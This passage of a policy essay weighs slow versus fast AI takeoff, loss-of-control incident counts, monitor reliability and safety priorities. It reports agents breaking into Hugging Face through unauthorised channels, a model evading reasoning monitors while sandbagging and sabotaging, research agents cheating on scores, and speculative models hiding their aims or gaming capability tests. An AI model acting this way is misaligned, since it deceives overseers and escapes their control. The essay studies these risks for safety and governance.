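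*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) rates loss-of-control events by how many people they affect, how severe the harm is, and how hard it is to interrupt. The Hugging Face attack was mild in severity but less so in persistence, since agents had been using unauthorised channels for more than two months before OpenAI stopped them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) puts three incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models at Level 2 of its scale for loss of control. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has said that "significant loss of control events" are already happening. People regained control in every case described here, so none was the lasting loss of control that researchers fear most.

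### What the counts measure

Reported loss-of-control incidents rose quickly in 2026. According to the OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), the Loss of Control Observatory, a government-funded British project, found more than 300 in July, nearly twice as many as in June. They include break-ins and cases in which an AI system lied or ignored instructions. Hindustan Times reports a rate of 11.3 a day in the 30 days to 7 August, only slightly above the previous peak of 10.5 a day in March.

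Such counts measure how much people can see, not how likely a catastrophe is. Anthropic's cases from April became public in July only because OpenAI's disclosure had prompted Anthropic to look for them. In September, OpenAI began publishing regular reports of misaligned behaviour, starting with six, as its *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* explains. The number of reports would have risen after that even if its models had behaved as before.

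Many incidents stay hidden for a long time. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* describes 59 public incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 that the company Manifold Security compiled. The median time from the first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days, and only 24 percent of the disclosures fully explained the cause. Bonta's office says that OpenAI alone has admitted to losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing, and Inc. Russia reports that most of those cases had not been public. Incident counts for recent months are therefore likely to grow.

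Misuse is probably even harder to count than misalignment. A laboratory can search its own records for a misbehaving agent, but criminals don't publish records of what they do, and nobody can monitor every copy of an openly released model. Public lists of incidents are therefore weak evidence of the actual ratio of misuse to misalignment.

People also blame AI for events it didn't cause. When Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and American air traffic systems had disruptions in November 2026, the US homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said a technology contact suspected superintelligence was the cause. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that investigations pointed to a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity.

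Testing models more thoroughly doesn't remove the problem. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ*, which covers an article OpenAI published on 3 December, explains that what auditors find depends on their methods, access and resources. Audit results don't show how often a problem occurs in ordinary use.

Even a perfect count of harms would not give the chance of a catastrophe, because the worst events are rare and may have no smaller version to count. If the chance of a major biological attack with AI were 5 percent a year, the chance of two years without one would still be about 90 percent. The lack of such an attack in 2025 and 2026 is therefore compatible with a risk that most people would find alarming. A large number of minor agent incidents is also hard to interpret. It could mean that a disaster is close, or that developers are finding faults while they are still easy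 to fix.

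## What carries over from the first phase to the second

What we learn from finding faults in today's AI systems will help after a jump in capability only if it still applies to much stronger systems. By then developers will have years of practice with weaker AI, and governments may have learned to respond when it goes wrong. Some researchers expect that experience to make the second phase safer. Others think safety methods will fail once AI is strong enough to take over, or that the jump will come from a kind of AI nobody has practised on.

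### Problems that appear first in weaker systems

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, argued that takeoff speed affects who works on making AI safe. In a fast takeoff, the danger never looks much more obvious than it does now, so the people who already worry about extinction do most of the relevant research. In a slow takeoff, many alignment problems appear first in systems too weak to cause a catastrophe. Companies then have commercial reasons to fix them, and they employ far more researchers than the safety community has.

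Shlegeris described the worried minority as working "across time" with future company researchers, who will be in charge of powerful systems but may not be cautious enough or plan far enough ahead. The minority's job is to find the problems companies will neglect. He had come to think companies would adopt simple versions of several well-known safety proposals anyway. For example, a company that uses AI to answer questions will naturally use it to check them too.

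OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack fits this account. The company built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time when run without the safeguards used in its products, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did.

One commenter objected that companies fix the problems people notice and leave the rest. When Facebook's news feed showed too much clickbait, users complained, which gave the company a reason to change it. A feed that only shows people what they already believe looks fine to each of them, so that problem lasts longer, and one that nobody connects with the feed may last indefinitely. The commenter thought that training AI on human approval would hide problems in the same way, so the risk of a takeover would never become more obvious. Shlegeris replied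 that people who used slightly misaligned systems every day would notice, and that small catastrophes would make the danger clearer. The break-ins of 2026 did make misbehaviour widely visible, but those failures left traces on other people's computers.

Another objection is that companies are solving a different problem. The forum post *Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment* argues that progress on making products behave well has given much of the safety community a false sense of security. Companies prefer this work because it is close to their expertise and experiments give quick feedback, whereas some experiments on aligning a superintelligence would require a good deal of theory first. By the post's standard, a system that helps a user break other models' safeguards for dangerous research isn't aligned, even though it is doing what the user wants.

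A long first phase also helps only if people use it. A third commenter pointed out that some research takes a fixed number of years however many people work on it, and that even correct ideas spread slowly. Geologists, for example, took decades to accept plate tectonics. If safety research finishes a year after takeoff ends, it will be late however long takeoff lasts.

### A test that nobody can run in advance

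Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that methods tested on weak AI systems will probably fail on strong ones. They divide AI development into a "Before" period, when AI systems can't kill everyone or stop people from changing the systems' goals, and an "After" period, when a system could do both and so must never try. Developers can test their methods only in the first period but will depend on them in the second.

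Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to choosing a colleague as dictator of a country after trying him out as mock dictator of a town. He may behave well in the town because the townspeople are watching and could still overpower him, so the trial doesn't show what he would do with an army. Likewise, an AI system with no realistic chance of taking over has little reason to try, so its good behaviour is weak evidence of how a system with a realistic chance would behave.

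Developers could simulate the opportunity, or study a system's internal workings and predict how it would respond. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that both methods depend on a theory of how the system thinks, which nobody could fully check in advance. If the system builds smarter successors, the theory must also cover how minds change from one generation to the next. They accept that engineers sometimes get things right the first time in conditions they couldn't test, as the builders of space probes have done. But they argue that this requires understanding the machine very well, and nobody understands AI that well yet.

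On this argument, gradual progress doesn't remove the problem, because the methods still have to carry over from harmless systems to dangerous ones. A jump would make things worse by leaving less time between the last harmless system and the first dangerous one.

In an online discussion of the book, one commenter answered that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, because conditions always differ in some way and it takes a further argument to show that a particular difference matters. An alignment researcher in the same discussion doubted that developers would get only one chance. He expected a long series of models, each a little more capable and trusted with a little more than the last, whose failures would grow visibly if alignment were going badly. For the first serious failure to be fatal, a model would have to hide its aims perfectly while still making mistakes at other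 tasks, and then wait for a later generation to act. He thought it more likely that people would get many warnings and explain them away.

His critics replied that a capable system would not reveal itself early, because that would be a bad strategy. Each failure that developers catch teaches them about systems that can be caught, and missing one at the last stage would be enough for disaster. A system might still gamble on a 10 percent chance of success if it expected its developer to replace it with a stronger system with different aims, and the attempt would warn developers. A system content for its successors to take over would have more reason to wait.

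The agents that attacked Hugging Face were reckless and left many traces, but they were trying to fool a scorer, not to gain lasting power. Their behaviour is therefore weak evidence of how patient a more strategic system would be.

Many people who take Yudkowsky and Soares's argument seriously don't share their confidence in it. The forum post *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* calls an AI takeover plausible but says there is no good case for putting the chance above 98 percent. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that the book offers an extended metaphor instead of a theory that data could refute. A Lawfare review says the book leaves several questions open, including what happens before the first superhuman system. The argument shows that tests on weaker systems can't prove a method will keep working on stronger ones, but it doesn't show that the method will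 fail.

### Whether misalignment grows or shrinks

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI and Harvard who wrote *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, expects to see warning signs before a catastrophe, mainly because he considers current misalignment "bounded", with no hidden aims behind it.

If misalignment stays bounded, developers can use AI to check AI. Adding monitors and improving their instructions would then catch more failures. Developers could also use monitors stronger than the model being watched, for instance by giving them more computing power. If they feared that the monitors would conspire with that model, they might have to rely on weaker models that they trusted more, because conspiring monitors could all miss the same failures.

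Barak points out that current models can already carry out long plans. An OpenAI model refuted an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry, and the summary of its reasoning ran to 125 pages. Some people respond that such models may already be scheming too well for anyone to notice. Barak accepts that scheming is hard to test for, and wants developers to monitor models throughout training to catch it while a model is still bad at hiding it.

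He doesn't expect misalignment to stay bounded automatically. When AI helps to build its successors, he suggests treating the series of models as one continuous process, in which the level of misalignment follows a differential equation, or a rule for how fast it changes. The rate is very unlikely to be exactly zero, so misalignment will either grow or shrink. The simplest such rule is:

dm/dt = k · m

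Here m is the level of misalignment, and k is positive if it grows and negative if it shrinks. If each generation were 20 percent more misaligned than the last, the tenth from now would be about six times as misaligned as today's. If each were 20 percent less misaligned, the tenth would be about a tenth as misaligned as today's. A jump would speed up either change because generations would follow each other more quickly.

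On this view, the first phase is valuable because developers can find out whether misalignment is growing or shrinking while they can still reverse the trend. Barak thinks they can make it shrink through investment and careful work, without new discoveries. But a steady trend in the first phase predicts the second only if k stays the same. Yudkowsky and Soares in effect deny that it will, since they expect a system's behaviour to change once it can take over.

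Barak presents the argument as informal. He doesn't define "bounded" precisely, and he doesn't claim that misalignment will stay bounded as AI improves. He also notes that misalignment has several dimensions, so describing it with a single number is a simplification. One kind could therefore shrink while another grows.

*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argues that training on text alone now looks unlikely to produce a coherent misaligned system, and that long training by trial and error on tasks that involve influencing the world is more worrying because it could reward gathering power and resources. The paper's author had put the chance that this would be catastrophic at 20 to 25 percent. The misaligned characters that models have adopted so far are also easy to recognise as misaligned, so developers may be gaining most of their experience with the easy kind of failure.

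### Evidence that safety methods keep working

According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, the company's newest model in September 2026, drew about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of over 54,000 internal coding tasks. But Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor. The model had more control over what it wrote and was less likely to include incriminating information.

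When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on tests without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes carried out sabotage without being caught. OpenAI saw no evidence that it hid messages inside ordinary-looking text. Forkast reports that monitors reading only the written reasoning caught under 11 percent of cases in which Astra was trying to evade them, compared with nearly all such cases for Sol.

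These tests show what Astra can do when told to hide, and OpenAI found it less likely than Sol to break security and safety rules overall. But these results may be connected, because a model that writes down less incriminating reasoning could draw fewer flags from monitors that read it, even if its behaviour hadn't improved. The result of the test based on the Hugging Face attack is harder to explain this way, because it concerns what the model did.

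Reading a model's reasoning is therefore the clearest case so far of a safety method that worked for one generation and much less well for the next. Tomek Korbak, who works at OpenAI, called the method a core part of the company's strategy with "no good substitute now", according to The Stack. Forkast attributes the change to a new design called recurrent depth, which leaves less readable traces of the model's reasoning. OpenAI's overview doesn't mention this. If Forkast is right, the method depended on a design choice that a company could change in a single generation, and automated researchers looking for efficiency might change many more such choices.

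Anthropic has evidence on the other side. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner describe a study that compared AI agents with 28 experienced people. The agents searched for ways to reduce ten measurable failures, such as deception. They developed their methods on small open models, and each attempt used about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The best methods also reduced the failures on tests the agents had never seen and on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. When the agents optimised for a single test, the improvement did not generalise, so success depended on having several different tests of each failure.

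Chen and colleagues also asked a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, to correct a stronger one, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions and closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released.

Sonnet 5 was optimising for this type of audit, which probably makes its result look better than it should. The two models are also close in ability, at 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At 15 points a year, that gap is less than two months of progress. After a jump, the gap between successive models could be far larger.

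The methods may also have reduced general ability somewhat. The ability to follow instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The study's check could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points, so it ruled out a collapse in ability but not a moderate loss.

Chen and colleagues expect harder problems as AI improves. Agents can't optimise against a failure that has no test, and some failures may be too rare or too new to have one. Others may appear only after an agent has worked for days, which would make each experiment much slower than the 30-minute runs in the study. They worry that alignment would then improve more slowly than capability.

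The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of those cases they retrained the same model in the hope of a luckier score, and none of the methods that the study reported as its best came from cheating. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning, but it warns that future models might not. OpenAI's results for Astra show that this warning is realistic.

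Other Anthropic research deals more directly with supervising a stronger system. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes AI agents that studied how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and did better than human researchers. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), also from Anthropic, connects this work to the problem of aligning models smarter than people. The agents' success is encouraging, but they improved the technique on today's models, which doesn't show whether it will work for a superintelligence.

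Anthropic has also found that teams of AI agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents. Automated research in the second phase would involve very large teams, larger than those in the July attack. A developer that tested its models one at a time could miss how they behave together.

The evidence so far suggests that safety methods can keep working across small steps in capability, although one of the most important methods weakened badly over a single step. Nobody has evidence about a large step, or about a system that could take over.

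### A jump from a different kind of AI

All these experiments involved large language models. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes (2025) predicts that such models will never reach superintelligence, however much developers improve them. He concedes he could be wrong and doesn't defend the prediction there. He expects someone to discover a different kind of learning algorithm, closer to the one the human brain uses.

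Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. Its design is simple enough for the genome to specify, yet people have used their brains to invent farming, computers and rockets, none of which the brain evolved for. People can learn new jobs without having their brains redesigned, and he expects a machine with a similar algorithm to work out new jobs for itself in the same way.

He guesses that training such a system to human level would take about one gaming computer's graphics chip. Getting from the first impressive version to superintelligence would then take only 0 to 30 person-years of research, compared with the millions he attributes to *AI 2027*. He expects this step to last two years at most, and perhaps almost no time.

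Byrnes uses a formula from Bostrom to explain his disagreement with others who expect a jump. In the formula, AI improves at a rate equal to the effort applied divided by the difficulty of improvement. Most of the others expect automated research to make effort grow faster than difficulty. Byrnes expects difficulty to be low, so the jump wouldn't need automated research. For example, a hundred people could do 30 person-years of work in under four months.

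In this case, the second phase would begin with a sharp speedup in progress while people still did most AI research, and AI systems would take over the research only afterwards. Measures such as the share of Anthropic's work that Claude leads might give no warning, since a small group elsewhere could cause the speedup.

First-phase experience would also help much less. Byrnes expects the new kind of AI to become superintelligent before anyone puts it to wide use, so there would be no customers to complain and few incidents to learn from. Tests would be less reliable because the system would keep learning and might later work out how to do something it had failed at in a test. He thinks tens of thousands of people or groups could train such a system, so watching the largest data centres would help only a little. By the time the new systems could help with alignment research, they would find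 it much easier to invent superintelligence. Byrnes therefore wants people to start preparing before this kind of AI looks relevant, partly by studying how brains work.

The brain shows that a very efficient learning algorithm is possible, but not that people will find one soon or that the remaining steps would be so short. Byrnes thinks AI of this kind is probably 5 to 25 years away. He also predicted that language models would remain ordinary research tools, like search engines or code editors. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that AI caused most of Anthropic's recent acceleration.

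Still, useful language models could help someone find a better algorithm. Automated research would then have caused the jump, as in the usual scenario, but the strongest systems would be unfamiliar in kind. Part of Byrnes's worry would therefore still apply even if he is wrong about who makes the discovery.

### Institutions

Institutions could carry over where technical methods don't, because courts, regulators and emergency services don't depend on a particular learning algorithm. In *The Order of AI Risks Matters* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023), Samuel Hammond argued that the order of events is decisive because weaker AI could wreck the institutions people would need to manage any later risk. Once AI is better than every human expert, even if it is not yet superintelligent, companies could copy it into billions of artificial workers, and the resulting upheaval could do that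 damage. He concluded that if people fail with superintelligence, it will probably be because they failed to adapt to weaker AI.

Hammond based the economic part on the Solow model, a standard account of growth in which doubling both capital and labour doubles output. With billions of AI workers, capital would limit output. If capital earns a third of all income, ten times as many workers using the same equipment would raise output about 4.6-fold. That would still be an enormous change for any government to manage.

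His argument is mostly about how failure carries over. But a state that coped well with ten years of gradual change might still be too slow for a jump that lasted months. At ten times the present pace, a delay like the 68 days OpenAI took to raise the alarm in 2026 would cover almost two years of progress at today's pace.

The argument also depends on economic upheaval being well under way before superintelligence arrives. Byrnes expects superintelligence to appear in a world much like today's. A company that automated its own research first could also reach it before the wider economy had changed much. Either way, governments would have had little practice in dealing with such upheaval.

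Barak doubts that extra time alone will make governments adapt. They responded quickly to COVID-19 but slowly to climate change, and he fears AI may be more like climate change, whose harms are spread out and politically disputed. The employment gap among young workers is a harm of that kind, since economists still disagree about its cause. A dramatic but limited incident might prepare institutions better than years of such harm.

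### Results that would favour each side

Some of these disagreements could narrow before a jump. The table gives results that would make each claim more or less likely.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing weaker systems prepares developers for stronger ones | Fixes still work several generations later, on tests that developers wrote afterwards | Visible failures decline, but auditors keep finding as many hidden ones |
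| Methods fail once a system could take over | Methods work less well the stronger the new system is, or models behave well only when they judge that they can't succeed | Models behave well when they believe they have a real chance to escape control |
| Misalignment is bounded and can shrink | Serious violations fall over several generations while monitors stay reliable | Models pursue a shared aim unrelated to their tasks, or monitors help them to hide |
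| The jump will come from a different kind of AI | A small team with few chips overtakes language models within a year or two | Language models carry out years-long projects without human help |
| Failure to adapt to weaker AI leads to failure with superintelligence | Disruption from weaker AI leaves governments unable to enforce their own rules on AI | A jump arrives before AI has changed the economy much |

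The claim about takeover is the hardest to test because nobody can safely give a dangerous system a real opportunity to take over. Developers can test part of it by measuring how a method's success changes with the capability gap between the system they developed it on and the system they use it on. Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 were 2 points apart on Epoch's index, and repeating the experiment with pairs of models 10 and 30 points apart would show whether a weaker model's corrections become less effective as the gap grows. A sharp decline would support Yudkowsky and Soares's view. If the success rate held steady, the methods would be more likely to survive a jump, although every model tested would still be too weak to take over.

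## What the division means for priorities

Even if the second phase is far more dangerous than the first, the most useful work today may be on the first. People can do more about AI systems they can already study than about systems nobody has built, and some of what they learn will still help later.

### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose that all catastrophes are equally bad, and that the chance of one is 2 percent in the first phase and, if the world gets through that, 10 percent in the second. The chance of getting through both phases is 0.98 × 0.90, or 88.2 percent, so the total risk is 11.8 percent.

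Suppose a government can afford one safety programme. Cutting first-phase risk by a tenth would lower total risk by 0.18 percentage points, while the same proportional cut in second-phase risk would lower it by 0.98 points, more than five times as much. It therefore seems that the government should spend everything on the second phase.

But work on the second phase may achieve less if people do it now, because they have to guess what later systems will be like. If it is only a fifth as effective, it cuts total risk by 0.20 points, almost the same as the first-phase programme. First-phase work may also help in the second phase, for example by leaving behind better monitoring tools or an experienced regulator. If the first-phase programme also lowered second-phase risk to 9.7 percent, it would cut total risk by 0.47 points.

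| Programme today | First-phase risk | Second-phase risk | Total risk | Points saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 10% | 11.80% | 0 |
| First-phase work | 1.8% | 10% | 11.62% | 0.18 |
| Second-phase work, fully effective | 2% | 9% | 10.82% | 0.98 |
| Second-phase work, a fifth as effective | 2% | 9.8% | 11.60% | 0.20 |
| First-phase work that carries over | 1.8% | 9.7% | 11.33% | 0.47 |

Small changes in the assumptions reverse the ranking. The first-phase programme only has to lower second-phase risk from 10 percent to about 9.98 percent to beat second-phase work that is a fifth as effective. Safety methods have a mixed record of carrying over to stronger models, so some carry-over is likely, but how much is a guess. If the chance of a jump to the second phase is only 50 percent, early work on that phase reduces risk by about 0.10 percentage points, roughly half as much as first-phase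 work does without any carry-over.

On the other hand, companies already have commercial reasons to fix the failures their customers see, so a charity that adds to this work may achieve much less than the example assumes. If it had a third of the effect for the same money, it would save only 0.06 points before any carry-over.

A funder could also wait to fund second-phase work. In the example, that work saves five times as much at the right time as it does now, so waiting is better if the chance of acting in time is above one in five. That chance depends on whether anybody would notice the shift to the fast phase and how much people could do in the few months that might remain.

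### What to leave to later AI

MacAskill and Moorhouse think people should leave a task to later AI if that AI will do so much of the work that early effort makes no lasting difference. For example, searching for new drugs by hand today helps only until AI takes over the search. They would start now on problems that will arrive before AI can help, and on problems where the chance to act will disappear by then.

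Some of those chances involve setting precedents. Governments are now settling norms on autonomous weapons, which could affect whether countries later build drone armies. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expected major new agreements on outer space by about 2027, and the last important one has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years.

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI researchers organise and refuse to work for companies or governments that cross agreed limits. Researchers will lose most of their bargaining power once AI can do their jobs, so they would have to organise before the second phase begins.

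Work today can also make later AI useful sooner. People could collect data on a particular problem, write down well-defined questions about it, or build tools for AI to use. Government rules often make it hard for civil servants who handle sensitive material to use the best public models, and MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to change those rules and train staff now.

Sometimes people have to delay a problem to leave it to later AI. For example, countries could agree not to send settlement craft beyond the solar system for now. Superintelligent advisers could then help them decide how to govern settlement before anyone claims another star.

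Sam Bowman, a safety researcher at Anthropic, came to a similar view about the company's work in *The Checklist* (2024). He expected most of that work to happen in the preparation period, before AI was powerful enough to transform the world, though concern about later periods would often motivate it.

Alignment research is the riskiest work to leave to AI, because people might be unable to tell whether the results are right. Researchers could therefore focus now on what they will need to judge AI's work later, such as tests for hidden faults and experts who can recognise a bad safety argument. If the safety tax peaks at mild to moderate superintelligence, as one argument holds, they would need these tests and experts most in the early part of the second phase.

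Early work could still be wasted. If the jump came from a different kind of AI, tests designed for language models might be useless, while trained people and clear standards of evidence would probably remain more useful.

### Restricting access or spreading it

People who fear misuse tend to favour restricting access to strong AI, while those who fear concentrated power tend to favour widening it. Barak warns in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* that a remedy for either danger can make the other worse. A government might reserve the best models for trusted customers, keep research secret or ban open model releases. These measures would make terrorism harder but leave fewer people in control of strong AI.

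Restricting access in the slow phase, when misuse is the main danger, would leave the strongest systems with a few companies and agencies just before a jump, when a lead would become most valuable. Spreading access after the jump would give everyone much more dangerous systems. Both are problems with restricting access first and spreading it later, which the two-phase division seems to support.

Barak gives a rough outline of how this could go wrong, with no probability attached. A terrorist group uses AI in an attack that does limited damage, and the US government panics and withholds all new models from the public. From then on, only national security agencies and the companies' own researchers use the best systems. Rumours spread about what these systems can do, China begins a secret programme, and one side eventually strikes first because it thinks its advantage is temporary. In this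 way, a response to first-phase misuse could create structural danger later.

He therefore prefers narrow restrictions aimed at dangers people can measure. In computer security, he would put at least as much effort into helping defenders as into blocking attackers, because AI makes it cheaper to fix bugs and could give a small hospital a security team that works around the clock. In biology, he wants models to refuse dangerous requests, but he expects refusals to delay misuse rather than prevent it, since openly released models will keep improving. He thinks governments should use that time to detect viruses early, make vaccines quickly and screen orders for synthetic DNA.

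Barak also wants the best systems to stay widely available. He argues that the riskiest uses of AI are in national security and in building its own successors, and that failures in those closed settings are more likely to go unnoticed. If a system is reliable enough for those uses, a company should also be able to make it safe enough for the public. He expects monitoring to deter criminals more than refusals do, since a North Korean officer might risk being refused but not having his plans exposed.

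This argument is stronger for misalignment than for misuse. Testing inside a company can show that a system follows instructions reliably, but such a system may still help a murderer among its millions of users. Monitoring works only while the model stays on the company's servers, and it requires reading private conversations. Barak would give that job to AI monitors with strict rules about what they may report, limits on how long they keep data, and no human access.

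Barak also disagrees with MacAskill and Moorhouse about how to stop people from using AI to seize power. MacAskill and Moorhouse want developers to decide in advance what an AI system should do if, for example, a president gives it an order that may violate the constitution. They think systems that refuse to help with extreme power-seeking, even when it is legal, could make a takeover harder.

Barak thinks any defence that depends on an AI system's good character will fail. A system on a classified network can't read the news or talk to outsiders, so it may lack the information to recognise that its task is part of a coup. Armed forces will also want systems that refuse less. He would not trust AI to decide when to leak state secrets either, and would rather use it as an inspector. It could read a huge number of secret documents and then have its memory erased, so courts, legislatures and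 journalists need access to strong AI.

Refusing an order takes much less independence than leaking a secret, so Barak's objection to AI whistleblowers is less persuasive against AI that only declines to help. Refusals and inspections could work together, since inspectors might catch a plot that no single AI system could recognise.

### Arriving early and slowing down later

In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued that the safest path to human-level AI was to start early and move slowly through takeoff. On this view, time during takeoff is more useful than time before it, because researchers can study powerful systems directly and governments respond to events they can see. Starting early is supposed to help because a few leading companies can agree to slow down more easily than many can. Also, if developers keep using the chips they have, they won't build up a large stock of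 spare computing power, or "overhang", that could turn a new method into a sudden leap.

MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly suggest that faster algorithmic progress now would use up some of the available improvements, so a later feedback loop could improve software less before it ran short of chips. The jump would begin sooner but might be less steep.

For example, suppose that on the present path AI takes over AI research in 24 months and reaches superintelligence six months later. Suppose also that an early push would bring full automation forward to 12 months from now but stretch the takeoff to 12 months. The world would lose 12 months of preparation and gain six months of takeoff. The trade is worthwhile only if a month during takeoff is worth more than twice as much as a month before it.

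The advice to hurry now also assumes that doing so will slow the last stage. A company can speed up by itself, but its ability to slow down later usually depends on its rivals. Faster progress now might bring the fast phase closer without anyone knowing how close it is. There is also less hope that a few companies could agree to slow down, since openly available models are now close behind the best closed ones. AI companies profit from the advice to hurry, which is a reason to want better evidence for it.

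Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, recommends a related plan called "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Developers would move quickly until they could build a superintelligent system, then pause briefly before using it fully. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal illness, because everyone alive will eventually die without new medicine. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and would have 1,400 if superintelligence kept their yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. On these assumptions, if the only choice were to launch now or never, launching would increase life expectancy unless the chance of catastrophe were above 97 percent.

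Delaying launch gives safety work time to reduce the risk, but people die in the meantime. On these assumptions, if the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent, waiting another year is worthwhile when it lowers that chance by about 2 percentage points or more. If safety work halved the risk every year, the best time to launch would be after about two and a half years, with the risk near 3 percent. If it cut the risk by only a tenth each year, waiting would gain less, and the best time would be after about eight months, with the risk still near 19 percent.

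Bostrom expects safety work to go unusually fast right after developers get the actual system to study. He assumes very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and slower progress after that. In many of his scenarios, the best pause therefore lasts between a few months and a few years. He also models safety tests, with developers launching sooner after good results and waiting longer after bad ones.

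These results depend on counting only people who are alive now. Someone who also counts future generations, who would never exist if humanity died out, should accept much longer delays. Bostrom argued in 2003 that, on this view, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they reduce the risk of extinction.

The burst of safety progress is also an assumption, and it might not happen if the new system could deceive the people studying it. A pause before public release would be safe only if it also limited internal use, because the dangers of the second phase could begin inside the company if the developer kept using the system to do AI research.

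A pause can also backfire. Bostrom lists ways this could happen, without estimating how likely each is. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another one when it matters. An exemption for national security could move AI into armed forces, with less public scrutiny and a greater risk of a coup. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, lifting it could cause the sudden leap it was meant to prevent.

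Barak adds that people mean very different things by a pause, which could cover training larger models, improving current ones, research that makes AI more capable, or new uses of AI. If companies stopped training but kept selling, they might compete even harder for customers before training resumed. A pause could be difficult to verify, because a cheat might disguise training as ordinary use. It might also protect today's leading companies, much as the nuclear non-proliferation treaty favoured the states that already had the bomb. Barak still thinks a verified pause should be an option, mainly because it could let safety research catch up.

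In July 2026, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other laboratories published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. When the blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reported on it, the letter had 1,224 signatures, and OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it. *Pacing the Frontier* argues that society may need "the option to buy time" to deal with new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight (quoted in Reece, 2026).

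Building the ability to slow AI development is a smaller commitment than a pause, because governments and companies could build it before agreeing on when to use it. It might be needed only near the shift from the slow phase to the fast one, so it would avoid some of the drawbacks of pausing too soon. But support for it may hide disagreement, because people who would never choose to slow down can still endorse having the ability to do so.

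In June 2026, Amodei published an essay on how governments should respond to rapid AI progress. Anthropic released it with a legislative proposal for testing leading models and a policy framework for people who lose their jobs, and said it intended to provide substantial financial backing. Mandatory tests could slow the fastest part of a jump, since a company would have to pass them before each release. But MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that such rules probably need international agreement, or they would only help countries that ignored them. Tests before release would also miss systems that a company kept for its own research.

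"Plan A", a proposal from the AI Futures Project, would have the United States and China negotiate a slowdown in AI development, with the aim of spreading the technology's power widely and keeping every step reversible. Under the plan, as described in an interview by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), economic growth would still roughly double every year, and only 8 percent of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s. Barak, who worries that a pause would concentrate power, was pleasantly surprised that the plan includes full transparency about research and wide access to AI. But a society with so little paid work would still face severe structural problems. Slowing AI down could give people time to align it without preserving their income or influence.

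### What to prepare before a jump

Chan and colleagues want governments to learn how far companies have automated AI research, develop ways to steer and slow a jump, and prepare society to adapt. They argue that governments must prepare and then act as evidence arrives, because ordinary lawmaking would be too slow.

To anticipate the shift from slow to fast takeoff, governments need information that only the companies have. Chan and colleagues suggest requiring companies to report how much of their research is done by AI, how quickly their algorithms are improving, and how they oversee AI that takes part in important research decisions. They also suggest collecting figures on how companies divide their research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research, which economists need to estimate the returns to research effort. Existing reporting laws either cover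 companies' internal use of AI poorly or don't specify what to report.

Reports might not be enough, so governments could also place independent inspectors inside some companies, much as American nuclear regulators station inspectors at power plants. These requirements would apply mainly to companies whose systems are among the best at AI research.

Companies may object that such reports would reveal their methods, which was part of Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's findings. Confidential reports to a government would reduce that risk but leave the public relying on officials' judgement. Information also helps only if somebody acts on it, and OpenAI missed early signs of the Hugging Face attack.

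A government therefore needs to decide in advance what would make it act. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest a trigger, such as AI doing half of the work of machine learning researchers. But AI could do that much without progress speeding up. A better trigger would also require evidence that progress has sped up, though waiting for that evidence might leave too little time for slow measures such as new laws. Governments could start preparing when AI does a certain share of the work, and impose restrictions when they measure a speedup.

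Chan and colleagues suggest that regulators could slow a jump by allowing a company to continue only if it monitored its automated researchers properly. Regulators could also limit how much capability may rise in a given period. Anthropic's models, for example, recently improved by about 29 points a year on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. A limit of 60 points a year would let that pace double, but if progress sped up tenfold, the limit would hold it to about a fifth of that speed. It would not affect any company until progress became much faster than it is now.

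A company could evade such a limit by making its models do badly on the tests, and a limit in one country would help rivals elsewhere. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to develop ways to check compliance with future agreements. They also suggest working with data centre operators on ways to pause particular AI research jobs without shutting down everything else.

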